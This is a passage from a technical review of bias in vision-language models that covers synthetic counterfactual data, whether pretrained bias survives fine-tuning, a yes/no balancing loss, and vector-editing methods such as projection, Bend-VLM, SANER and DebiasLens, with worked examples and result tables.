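An image generator can also put its own stereotypes into the new data. *Balancing the Picture* warns that asking a generator to make someone more feminine may add pink clothes, and asking it to make someone more masculine may add a beard. A model trained on such pictures would learn new proxies. Newer generators still have this problem. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) found bias in 25.9 percent of the photo-style pictures from proprietary models, and in a considerably higher share of their comics.

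The generator may restore the correlation that the new examples were meant to break. When Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for water birds on land, more than half of the example pictures they show contained water, even though the prompt excluded it. Fine-tuning the generator with DreamBooth on real pictures from each group raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.6 to 89.3 percent. But fine-tuning this way requires real pictures of the rare group. In the extreme version of UTKFace, the researchers had to generate girls with models fine-tuned on boys. Some of the resulting pictures still showed boys, and others looked nothing like the dataset. The CLIP filter let the second kind through because they did show girls, and there were too few real pictures of girls to compare them with.

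A simpler remedy is to name the attribute in the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues observed less bias with "male CEO" and "female CEO" than with "CEO" alone. They also prompted the generator to avoid make-up and jewellery. They don't report how much either step helped.

Hirota and colleagues checked their edited images for unintended changes. They generated 30 versions of each edit and chose the one that ranked best on three scores: how well it matched the prompt, whether an object detector found the same objects as in the original, and how closely its colours matched the original's. Human judges then compared the chosen versions with the originals.

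| Judged the same as in the original | Random choice | All three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Objects held or nearby | 9% | 57% |
| Colours of objects | 7% | 46% |
| Skin tone | 18% | 29% |
| Gender as requested | 94% | 95% |

The filters clearly work, but the edits that pass them are far from true counterfactuals. Gender was almost always right, but the objects had changed in more than four out of ten pictures and the skin tone in about seven out of ten. Random changes would mostly add noise, but if the edits tend to remove the tools women were holding, the dataset has a new association bias. A team can check for this by repeating the earlier benchmark test on its edited pictures. With the people blacked out, a classifier should do no better than chance at guessing their gender.

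Changing less of the picture makes such errors less likely. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits only the face, though its purpose is to measure bias rather than to train models. A smaller edit can also fail to change the attribute convincingly. When *Balancing the Picture* pasted a random face of the intended gender onto each person, CLIP recognised that gender only 67.9 percent of the time, perhaps because the hair, body and clothes still suggested the other gender.

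## Fine-tuning a trained model

Most teams start from a model that another organisation has trained and fine-tune it on a smaller dataset of their own. Someone who wants to sort staff photographs by occupation, for example, might fine-tune CLIP on a few thousand labelled pictures. To reduce bias, they could choose a less biased starting model, correct bias in their own dataset, or penalise bias during training. Which of these is worth the effort depends partly on whether the original model's bias survives fine-tuning.

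### The bias transfer hypothesis

Much of the early work on this question used text-only language models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes in a pretrained model carry over to its fine-tuned versions and do harm there. They tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a 2019 model trained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned the model to guess a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed and, separately, to recognise toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

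Before fine-tuning, they measured how much more probable RoBERTa found "she" than "he" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon". After fine-tuning, they computed for each occupation

ratio = (share of she/her biographies recognised) / (share of he/him biographies recognised)

which is 1 if the model recognises women and men in that occupation equally well.

If bias transfers, changing the pretrained model should change this ratio. Steed and colleagues added random noise to RoBERTa's word vectors, removed the directions that correspond to gender, and in some runs skipped pretraining by starting from random weights. These changes had little effect on bias in the biography task. However strongly they applied the gender correction, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. Even the network without pretraining had nearly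 the same pattern of bias across the 28 occupations.

Pretraining mattered somewhat more for toxic comments. Removing it modestly reduced the typical bias against comments that mention an identity group, but did not reduce the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay".

A regression then compared two possible predictors of the final bias: the pretrained model's bias and the share of each occupation's fine-tuning biographies that used she/her pronouns. A 10 percent increase in that share was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in the ratio. A reduction in the pretrained model's bias about as large as the one the correction had produced for nurses was associated with only a 0.5 percent change in the ratio.

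Steed and colleagues deleted biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, but the bias hardly changed. The share of she/her biographies in an occupation predicts the bias but doesn't cause it. Biographies of female and male surgeons differ in their wording even without pronouns, and deleting some of them doesn't change the wording of the rest.

Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the tests with BERT, a similar model. They also searched BERT's vectors for words close to "he" or "she", deleted the 75 they found from all the biographies, and fine-tuned BERT on the remaining text. Bias fell for every occupation. Rebalancing again had no effect, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that even slight changes to how often words occur together have a significant effect.

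For the toxic comments, removing every mention of the identity groups from the fine-tuning data reduced bias in both studies only if the model had no pretraining. Steed and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model rated the word "gay" on its own as toxic. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned the word's use as an insult from the web, in which case deleting words from the fine-tuning data could not remove that association. A pretrained model's bias can therefore persist when the fine-tuning data contain nothing to contradict it.

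### Corrections that carried over

An earlier study had reached a more hopeful conclusion about correcting the starting model. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa in two rounds. In the earlier round they fine-tuned it on one dataset with a debiasing loss, and in the later round they fine-tuned the result on another dataset with no correction. For hate speech, the debiasing loss was

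loss = task loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

where w runs over words for groups, such as "Muslim", and φ(w) is how much the prediction changes when that word is deleted. The penalty discourages the model from basing its decision on the name of a group.

The table shows how far the false alarm rate for sentences about each group departs from the overall rate, summed over all groups. Lower is better. The Gab posts come from a social network and the Stormfront posts from a white supremacist forum.

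| Training | Gab, then more Gab | Stormfront, then Gab | Gab, then Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later dataset only, no correction | 21.5 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Both datasets, no correction | 17.7 | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Both datasets, correction in the earlier round | 10.0 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Later dataset only, with correction | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The correction clearly carried over when both rounds used posts from the same source. When the source changed, most of the improvement came from the extra training data, which helped even without a correction. For Stormfront followed by Gab, the further drop from 14.0 to 12.2 is smaller than the variation between runs. Correcting the model in the final round worked much better in all three cases.

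In one exception, Jin and colleagues moved from occupation prediction to working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the corrected model was slightly more biased than one that had not been corrected beforehand.

One way to try to preserve a correction is to freeze the encoder and train only the final layer on the new data. Doing so lowered the Gab score from 12.2 to 7.8 but raised the Stormfront score from 6.9 to 8.2, and it made both classifiers less accurate. Jin and colleagues think a frozen encoder is less flexible and so relies more on simple, misleading cues.

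Some of these corrections probably lasted when those of Steed and colleagues did not because they were of a different kind. Steed and colleagues removed directions from the word vectors, so the rest of the network could relearn the same associations. Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to do a similar task without relying on certain words. They also found that the corrected model started the later round with small gradients for those words, so the new training did little at first to bring the old behaviour back.

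### Overwriting bias in vision models

Fine-tuning data had a clearer effect on image classifiers. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) deliberately created a biased model by training it to tell men from women. They then fine-tuned it to recognise 11 attributes of celebrities, such as earrings and brown hair, using 1,024 pictures for each. For seven attributes, the fine-tuned model was no more biased than models whose initial training was less biased, but for the other four, the original bias persisted.

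Bias was more likely to persist when the fine-tuning data contained few pictures, when the attribute correlated strongly with gender in that data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. For earrings, which are easy to see, about 512 pictures were enough to make the choice of starting model irrelevant, while bags under the eyes, which are subtler, required about 4,096.

Wang and Russakovsky then tried to remove the bias by changing the fine-tuning data. In one experiment, the dataset had equal numbers of men and women, but women made up 20 percent of the people with eye bags. A model fine-tuned on these pictures wrongly labeled men as having eye bags far more often than it did women. The researchers raised the women's share in the fine-tuning data by swapping in new pictures or reweighting the existing ones, but kept it at 20 percent in the test set. AUC measures accuracy (0.5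 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and the gap is the difference between the false alarm rates for men and women, in percentage points.

| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUC, new pictures | Gap, new pictures | AUC, weights | Gap, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.89 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Going from 20 to 30 percent removed about 40 percent of the gap without visibly reducing accuracy. Going to 40 percent nearly closed the gap but slightly reduced accuracy. Weights helped less than new pictures, but they are free.

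Small changes to the fine-tuning data also helped models recognize objects that look different around the world, and helped more than replacing the whole pretraining dataset. The researchers fine-tuned models on 128 pictures of household objects, 90 percent from COCO, which mostly shows richer regions, and 10 percent from Dollar Street, which is more geographically diverse. A model pretrained on ImageNet then got 8.4 percent of the Dollar Street test pictures right, and one pretrained on a geographically diverse dataset got 13.1 percent. When Dollar Street's share of the 128 pictures rose to 20 percent, or about 13 more pictures, the ImageNet model reached 21.7 percent. All of these accuracies are low, especially since an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top five guesses.

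Rebalancing probably worked here and failed on the biographies because the models could use different shortcuts. Gender is visible in a portrait, so a model can learn to associate men with eye bags, and changing the counts weakens that association. In the biographies, the pronouns were already gone, and the bias came from many small differences in wording that the counts don't capture.

### Tests on newer and multimodal models

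RoBERTa and the vision models are small and old by current standards, and none of them combines images with text. In August 2025, Ramos and colleagues tested bias transfer in vision-language assistants. They took ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different amounts of bias, and used each as the image encoder of an assistant. They trained only the small network connecting CLIP to the language model, using the same data each time. They compared each CLIP model's bias with that of its assistant, using several measures of bias in answering questions and writing captions.

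None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. Ramos and colleagues think that the connecting network learns to translate every CLIP model's vectors into a form the language model can use, which makes the assistants alike. As evidence, they compared how the models arrange the same pictures in their vector spaces. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two models was 0.940 for the original CLIP models and 0.994 for the outputs of the connecting networks.

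This evidence doesn't establish that CLIP's bias is largely irrelevant to the assistant. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test would have missed a moderate effect. The similarity scores were also high to begin with, so it is hard to judge how much a rise of 0.054 matters. Still, a team that picks the CLIP model with the lowest bias score shouldn't expect the least biased assistant.

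By contrast, *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied CLIP-style models without fine-tuning and found an average correlation of 0.83 between bias in their vectors and bias in their image searches. This isn't surprising, because these searches use the vectors directly.

Bias also persists in language models after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches them to follow requests. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, gave pretrained and instruction-tuned models sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun refers to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. After tuning, the average size of the bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 percentage points for Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 for Falcon 40B. The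 pattern across occupations hardly changed, with correlations between the two versions of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon.

As in the comparison of LAION with CLIP, a high correlation doesn't show how large a bias is or where it came from. The averages are a better guide to how much bias remains. In the biography task, the RoBERTa network without pretraining had no bias from pretraining to inherit, yet it had a correlation of 0.93 with the pretrained one after both had learned from the same biographies. Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim, but inheritance is the natural explanation for their result, since instruction tuning is short compared with pretraining and mostly concerns other things.

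Sivakumar and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier work partly to measurement. They used the same measure before and after fine-tuning, whereas Steed and colleagues compared pronoun probabilities before fine-tuning with recognition rates after it. A University of Edinburgh thesis, *Fairness in transfer learning for natural language processing*, also attributes many contradictory results to differences in metrics, and found that the most common bias measure for pretrained language models does not predict bias in later tasks.

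### How the results fit together

Most of these findings fit a rough rule of thumb:

bias after fine-tuning ≈ w × (bias of the pretrained model) + (1 − w) × (bias in the fine-tuning data)

The weight w is 1 if there is no fine-tuning, as in the image searches. It stays high if the fine-tuning is short or is not on the task used to measure bias, as with instruction tuning. It gets close to 0 when a model is fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples of that task, as with the biographies. In the celebrity example, it fell as the number of pictures grew. It can also differ between kinds of bias. When CLIP received balanced data only at the end of training, representation bias changed much more than association bias.

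Under this rule, balanced fine-tuning data may not be enough to remove the bias. Suppose the pretrained model has an association bias of 0.15 for engineers and w is 0.25. Balanced data would leave a bias of 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.04. To reach zero, the fine-tuning data would need a bias of −0.05, with slightly more engineers among the women than among the men. Wang and Russakovsky likewise advise teams to be ready to over-correct.

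The rule has two weaknesses. First, a team may not be able to measure the "bias in the fine-tuning data", because it includes wording and backgrounds as well as counts. Second, an assistant has more than one pretrained part, and if Ramos and colleagues are right, the image encoder's bias has a small weight, while the language model's may have a large one.

The results suggest that a team with a few hundred or a few thousand examples would do better to correct those examples before searching for a better starting model. They also favour making any correction in the last round of training, since further training can undo an earlier one. If the model is an assistant, the team may have no suitable examples to rebalance, because the bias appears in answers to questions that are not in its data. The team can then fine-tune the model with a loss that targets those answers.

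### A loss that evens out "yes" and "no"

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) tested open-source assistants for gender bias. The researchers collected 5,000 pictures of adults, excluding any that revealed the person's job, and asked about 20 personality traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations. A typical question was "Could developer be a better match for this individual's skills and abilities?" The assistant had to choose between "yes", "no" and "unsure", listed in varying order as options A, B and C. The correct answer is "unsure", since the pictures contain no information about the person's traits, skills or occupation.

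A trait, skill or occupation counted as biased if the average probability of "yes" differed significantly between pictures of men and women (p < 0.001 in a t-test). Nearly all of the 22 assistants showed bias on more than 60 percent of the traits. They tended to link negative traits such as "arrogant" with men. Their occupational biases mostly matched the US labour market and were strongest in some of the newest and most capable models.

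To reduce the bias, the researchers trained five of the assistants with the loss

loss = | p(yes) − 0.5 | + | p(no) − 0.5 |

If an assistant gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The loss is zero when both probabilities are 0.5. It pushes the answers for every picture towards these same values rather than comparing men with women, so the training pictures don't need gender labels.

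The researchers used this loss with four methods, which differ in what they change:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights in the language model's transformer layers.
- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the rank of 128 used here means training about 1 million numbers instead of 16.8 million. The team can switch the addition off again at any time.
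- Prompt tuning changes no weights. It inserts 20 extra vectors before the user's prompt and trains those. They work like an instruction, but don't correspond to any words.
- Pruning deletes parts of the network.

To decide what to prune, the researchers estimated the importance of each weight w as | w × ∂loss/∂w |, which is roughly how much the loss would change without it. They calculated this for both the debiasing loss and the error on MME, a general benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images. They then deleted the parts that were most important for bias relative to their importance for MME.

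The fifth method, prompt engineering, only adds a written request not to judge people by their appearance.

### What each method achieved and cost

The researchers trained on half of the traits, skills and occupations and tested on the other half. The bias columns show the share of tested items that were still biased, averaged over the five assistants. MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general image understanding.

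| Method | Biased traits | Biased skills | Biased occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1,774 |
| Prompt engineering | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 1,728 |
| Prompt tuning | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 762 |
| Pruning, 10% removed | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1,474 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 1,470 |
| LoRA | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 1,532 |

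Full fine-tuning almost halved the share of biased occupations, and LoRA cut it by about a third. The tested occupations were not in the training set, so the models must have learned something more general than a list of jobs. But full fine-tuning lowered the MMBench score by a quarter, while LoRA lowered it by a tenth. The researchers recommend full fine-tuning for a stronger correction and LoRA for a more cautious one.

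The case for LoRA is weaker for occupations alone. The written request reduced the share of biased occupations to 0.41, nearly as low as LoRA's 0.38, with a similar loss on MMBench and a much smaller loss on MME. LoRA's advantage is in skills and traits, where the request had little effect.

Prompt tuning has by far the lowest bias scores, but the assistants had largely stopped working. They scored 762 points on MME, well below the roughly 1,050 expected from random guessing, so their low bias scores don't show successful debiasing. Prompt tuning trains the fewest parameters of any of the methods, yet it did the most damage. Its 20 vectors come before every question, including the benchmark questions, and the easiest thing for them to learn may be to make the model equally likely to choose A, B or C.

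Pruning performed poorly in a different way. As the share of the network removed rose from 10 to 50 percent, the share of biased occupations showed no steady trend (0.33, 0.47, 0.35, 0.24 and 0.31), while the MMBench score fell at every step, from 0.38 to 0.05. If the bias sat in a few separable parts of the network, deleting those parts first should have reduced it early, with little loss in MMBench score. These results suggest that the bias isn't confined to such parts, or at least that this estimate of importance doesn't identify them.

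### The model that became more biased

The averages hide large differences between assistants. Fine-tuning worked best on InternVL2-8B, the most capable and the most biased of the five. There, it halved the share of biased traits and almost eliminated biased skills and occupations. Fine-tuning increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had the least to begin with, and full fine-tuning increased it more than LoRA did. The researchers suggest that the method is too aggressive for a model with mild bias.

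The way they count bias offers another possible explanation. A t-test compares the gap between men and women with the spread of the answers within each gender:

t = gap / (spread × √(2/n))

where n is the number of pictures per gender. Suppose that for 500 pictures of each gender, the average probability of "yes" differs by 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.10. Then t is 3.2, just below the threshold of about 3.3, and the occupation counts as unbiased. The debiasing loss pulls all the answers towards the same value, so it reduces the spread as well as the gap. If the gap falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.025, t rises to 6.3. The occupation now counts as biased although the gap has halved.

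Reporting the size of the gaps before and after training would show whether this happened to LLaVA-1.5-13B, and a team that repeats this test should look at both numbers. The team should also measure bias before deciding to fine-tune, since a mildly biased model has little to gain and will probably still lose some general ability.

### Even odds are not "unsure"

A more basic problem is what the loss rewards. The probabilities of the three answers add up to about 1, so whenever "yes" and "no" are both at or below 0.5, the loss works out as

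loss = (0.5 − p(yes)) + (0.5 − p(no)) = 1 − p(yes) − p(no) = p(unsure)

The loss penalises an assistant for honestly answering "unsure". An assistant that is certain it should say "unsure" gets a loss of 1, the same as one that is certain a woman should be a nurse. The best possible assistant under this loss would say "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, whoever is in the picture. This would treat men and women equally, but a recruiter who asked whether someone in a photograph can work under pressure would get an arbitrary "yes" or "no" instead of "unsure".

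The researchers knew that "unsure" was the better answer but did not train for it because many of the models initially gave it a low probability. They set the target at 0.5 to keep the models from lowering both probabilities and losing the ability to follow the prompt.

The probability of "unsure" rose anyway in the examples the researchers show, where the three options ended up about equally likely. They attribute this to the shuffled order of the options. Since "yes" could be A, B or C, the models partly learned to spread their probability across the letters, whatever each one stood for. So the higher probability of "unsure" doesn't show that the models had learned to recognise a question they can't answer.

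Assistants can learn to answer "unsure" when a picture can't answer the question. InternVL2-26B, one of the larger models in the study, preferred "unsure" in 57 percent of cases with no debiasing. A team could train for this directly, for example with the loss −log p(unsure) on questions that a picture can't answer. It would also have to include questions that a picture can answer, or the assistant might learn to say "unsure" to everything.

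Mixing in ordinary questions might also reduce the loss of general ability. The debiasing loss contains no term for correct answers, so nothing in the training discourages a model from becoming indifferent between "yes" and "no" on questions that do have an answer. A combined loss would be

loss = debiasing loss + λ × ordinary loss on answerable questions

where a larger λ protects general ability at the expense of debiasing. The comparison of the five methods did not include this version, so its fine-tuning results may overstate what a careful team would have to give up.

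Some methods that leave the weights unchanged lower benchmark scores much less than fine-tuning does. Zhao and colleagues adjust the model's attention to the image while it answers. On POPE, which tests whether assistants report objects that aren't in the image, this changed the accuracy of three assistants by between +0.4 and −1.9 points. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) changes how the model selects words, and reports an average loss of 0.93 percent on MMBench, compared with 9.6 percent for LoRA. The two figures come from different sets of assistants, but the tenfold difference is large enough that these methods are worth trying before fine-tuning.

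## Editing a model's internal representations

A team can also leave the weights unchanged and correct the vectors the model computes from each picture or query. Researchers developed most of these methods for CLIP-style models, whose only output is a vector, so the correction is one extra step after the encoder. The team can adjust it or switch it off at any time.

### Removing a gender direction

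The simplest edit is projection, which assumes that the model represents gender along one direction of its vector space. To find the direction, one can take the vector for "a photo of a man", subtract the vector for "a photo of a woman", and scale the difference to length 1. If g is the result, projection removes the part of a text vector z that lies along g:

z′ = z − (z · g) g

Suppose CLIP's vectors had only three coordinates, with the first for gender, the second for people at work and the third for hard hats. The table compares the text "engineer" with a picture of a man in a hard hat and a picture of a woman without one.

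| Coordinate | Text "engineer" | Man's image | Woman's image | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.28 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.34 |
| Person at work | 0.768 | 0.48 | 0.8 | −0.25 |
| Hard hat | 0.576 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.37 |

All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their coordinates. It is 0.905 for the man and 0.446 for the woman, a gap of 0.46. Projection sets the first coordinate of the text vector to 0, which reduces the gap to 0.12. The text vector now has no gender component, but "engineer" still matches hard hats, and the man is wearing one. The hat is a proxy for gender, like the cockpit in the training data. Deleting the third coordinate too would be a poor solution, because the model would no longer recognise engineers by their equipment.

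Projection can even increase bias. If the text's gender coordinate were −0.1, a slight lean towards women, it would almost exactly offset the effect of the hat. Removing that coordinate would increase the gap from almost zero to 0.12.

This seems to happen in real models. In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched the FairFace photographs for negative stereotypes such as "delinquent" and measured Max Skew by gender. Projection cut the score from 0.300 to 0.155 in a larger CLIP model but raised it from 0.338 to 0.520 in a smaller one.

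Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, who applied projection to CLIP's text vectors, also found cases where it did not help. They suspected that a few prompts give a poor estimate of the gender direction. Their remedy uses pairs such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", whose vectors should be the same once gender is gone. Starting from the ordinary projection matrix P₀, they look for a matrix P that minimises

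‖P − P₀‖² + (λ / number of pairs) × Σ ‖Pzᵢ − Pzⱼ‖²

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the vectors of a pair. A formula gives the exact answer, so the method needs no training. On the blond-hair task, the larger CLIP model had a worst-group accuracy of 72.8 percent, which became 71.1 with plain projection and 76.1 with the calibrated version. But in the stereotype searches, calibration made the smaller model's skew worse still, at 0.606.

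### Using pictures to find what projection missed

Bend-VLM, which Gerych and colleagues propose, adds a second step to deal with the remaining gap. In the first step, a language model rewrites a query such as "a photo of a nurse" into versions for a male and a female nurse. Projection then removes the directions that separate these versions from the original query, along with a general gender direction. The method tailors the directions to each query because the difference between a male and a female nurse may differ from that between a baby boy and a baby girl.

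The second step uses a collection of pictures with gender labels. Bend-VLM finds the 100 men and the 100 women whose pictures best match the query and averages each set, which gives the vectors μ₁ and μ₂. It then makes the smallest change to the text vector that leaves it equally similar to both averages. With two groups, this amounts to another projection:

z* = z′ − k (μ₁ − μ₂), where k = (μ₁ − μ₂) · z′ / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

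followed by scaling z* to length 1. The direction now comes from pictures of men and women who match the query, so it includes hats and other proxies as well as gender.

Using the two example pictures as the averages, this step gives both a similarity of 0.71. It does this by setting the text's gender coordinate to −0.08, which slightly favors women to offset the effect of the hat. A woman who wore the hat and otherwise had the man's coordinates would score 0.80, compared with his 0.71. That may be fine for a search engine that needs a balanced page of results, but it is less suitable for classifying individual photographs, where two people in the same scene should get the same answer.

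Bend-VLM reduced the skew in the FairFace searches to 0.080 for the smaller model and 0.086 for the larger one. These tests were favourable to it because the labelled pictures came from the other half of the same dataset. A team whose reference pictures differ from its users' pictures may benefit less. Each new query also requires a call to a language model. The effect on written captions was less clear. The researchers picked 20 pictures for which a captioning model had written harmful captions. After the correction, 6 captions were less harmful, 3 more harmful and 11 about the same.

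### Learned corrections

A team can also train a correction instead of calculating it from a formula. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) places a few trainable vectors in front of each text query and leaves CLIP's weights frozen. Adversarial training adjusts the vectors so that a second network, the adversary, can't predict a person's gender from the picture's similarity to queries such as "a smart person". The training also uses CLIP's usual loss to keep pictures matched with their captions.

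DeAR similarly trains a small layer to calculate a correction, called a residual, and subtracts it from each image vector so that an adversary can no longer detect the person's gender. Both methods need pictures with gender labels. The prompt method also learned from only ten concepts, which may be why it generalises unevenly. On FairFace, it cut Max Skew from 0.229 to 0.123 for adjectives but only from 0.337 to 0.299 for occupations, and the score rose slightly for activities.

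In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid gender labels by working with captions. From "A woman is eating salad", their program makes a neutral version with "person" and another with "man". They train a residual layer on top of CLIP's text encoder with a loss that is zero when the neutral caption is equally similar to the male and female ones. Two further losses keep the vectors of the original captions close to their original values and matched with their pictures. The layer should therefore learn to change the vector for "a person is eating salad" and leave the one for "a woman is eating salad" alone.

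Training used about 170,000 image-caption pairs from COCO. Max Skew for occupations fell from 0.337 to 0.145 on FairFace, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 65.4 to 65.2 percent. Everyday captions mention far more jobs and activities than a list of ten concepts, which probably explains much of the advantage over adversarial prompts.

### Coordinates, directions and subspaces

In the three-coordinate example, gender had its own coordinate. CLIP's training objective gives no reason to expect this, because it depends only on similarities between vectors, and rotating the whole vector space doesn't change those. Some methods edit individual coordinates anyway. SFID, a 2024 method, finds the 100 coordinates that best predict gender and replaces their values with averages from pictures where a classifier is unsure of the person's gender.

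In November 2025, *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* tested how much this removes by training a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict an attribute from a model's internal vectors. The paper compared SFID with its own method, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction it uses, trains another classifier on what remains, and repeats. The removed directions form a subspace. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on FairFace image vectors after each correction for gender.

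| Correction | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| 100 of 512 coordinates replaced (SFID) | 94.0 | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| 1 direction removed | 92.9 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
| 5 directions removed | 67.7 | 71.5 | 60.1 |
| 10 directions removed | 59.3 | 71.5 | 59.8 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 14.3 | 11.1 |

Replacing a fifth of the coordinates left almost all of the information about gender intact, and so did removing a single direction. Removing ten directions for gender brought the gender probe's accuracy close to chance without affecting race or age. But removing ten directions for age also lowered the gender probe's accuracy to 55.5 percent, so a team that corrects for age this way could lose most of the gender information too.

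The researchers also object to editing coordinates because different attributes share them. Of the 100 coordinates most useful for gender, 37 were also among the top 100 for race. But age and race shared only 20, close to the average of 19.5 that two random sets of 100 would share. The probe results support the researchers' view more strongly than this overlap does.

Removing gender can also make other biases matter more. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, show that when projection shortens a vector and the system rescales it to length 1, every remaining similarity grows by the factor

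‖z‖ / ‖z′‖

In the engineer example this is only 1 / 0.96, or 1.04, but with a gender component of 0.6 it would be 1.25. Rescaling a search query doesn't change the order of the results, because it multiplies all the similarities by the same number. The order can still change, because the remaining features determine the ranking once gender no longer affects it. In the earlier Bend-VLM experiments, projecting out gender increased racial skew in searches for hair colours by about 36 percent. The full Bend-VLM method also increased it, but its second step alone did not.

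*Wring Out the Bias* proposes rotating the vector instead. The method, called WRING, replaces the component that projection removes with one of the same length that is equally similar to every group, so no rescaling is necessary. In the researchers' tests, rotation changed bias in other attributes less than projection did, but their measure counts a reduction in racial bias the same as an increase. Rotation had a smaller advantage in accuracy on celebrity photographs. Worst-group accuracy by gender rose from 72.8 percent to 78.9 percent with projection and 80.6 percent with rotation. For age, skin tone and nose shape, which the correction did not target, the two methods were within one percentage point of each other.

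### Removing only part of the gender component

*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) identifies another weakness in how Chuang and colleagues used projection. Their method removes the vectors for prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", so it also removes some of the meaning of "doctor", which both prompts contain. Lian and colleagues remove only the difference between the two. They estimate it by having a language model write several phrasings for each gender, such as "a man doctor" and "a masculine doctor" for men, and averaging the vectors of each set.

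They also keep some of the gender component on purpose. If the part of the vector along the gender direction has length a and the rest has length b, full projection reduces a to zero and the similarity to the original vector to b. Their formula chooses a point in between, where

(gender component kept) / a = (similarity lost) / (1 − b)

In the engineer example, a is 0.28 and b is 0.96, and both sides of the equation come to 0.39. The gender coordinate falls from 0.28 to 0.11, and the vector loses 39 percent as much similarity as it would under full projection. The method needs no training or labelled pictures, and it applies to image vectors as well as text vectors.

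| Method | COCO, right image in top 5 (%) | COCO, Max Skew | Flickr30K, right image in top 5 (%) | Flickr30K, Max Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 83.8 | 0.134 | 91.0 | 0.203 |
| Projection (Chuang and colleagues) | 74.5 | 0.136 | 84.4 | 0.141 |
| Partial removal (Lian and colleagues) | 81.1 | 0.101 | 90.4 | 0.118 |

The Flickr30K scores are for gender, and the COCO scores are for combinations of gender and skin tone. Partial removal beats projection on every measure, and by a large margin on search quality. It leads to less skew even though it keeps some gender information, partly because Lian and colleagues also corrected the images. When they corrected only the text, Max Skew on Flickr30K was 0.133, just slightly better than projection's 0.141.

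The "utility guarantee" in the title limits how far the corrected vectors can move from the originals, and so how much the similarity between an image and a text can change. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee accuracy on any particular task.

### Switching off features with DebiasLens

The methods so far treat a vector as a set of directions whose meaning a person has to supply. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find meaningful features on its own. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, February 2026) uses one in DebiasLens, a four-step method.

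1. Train the autoencoder. It takes the vector v from the last layer of CLIP's image or text encoder, turns it into a list of feature values eight times as long, and reconstructs v from that list. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values, so most features are zero for any given input. An and colleagues used FairFace pictures for the image encoder and COCO captions for the text encoder, without gender labels.
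2. Find the features for each group. This step does need labels. A feature counts as specific to women if it is active for at least 90 percent of the women but falls short of that threshold for the men. Among these, DebiasLens picks the feature with the highest average value for women, and it does the same for men.
3. Set the chosen features to zero and reconstruct the vector from the rest. Call the result v̂.
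4. Mix the reconstruction with the original: v′ = 0.6 v̂ + 0.4 v.

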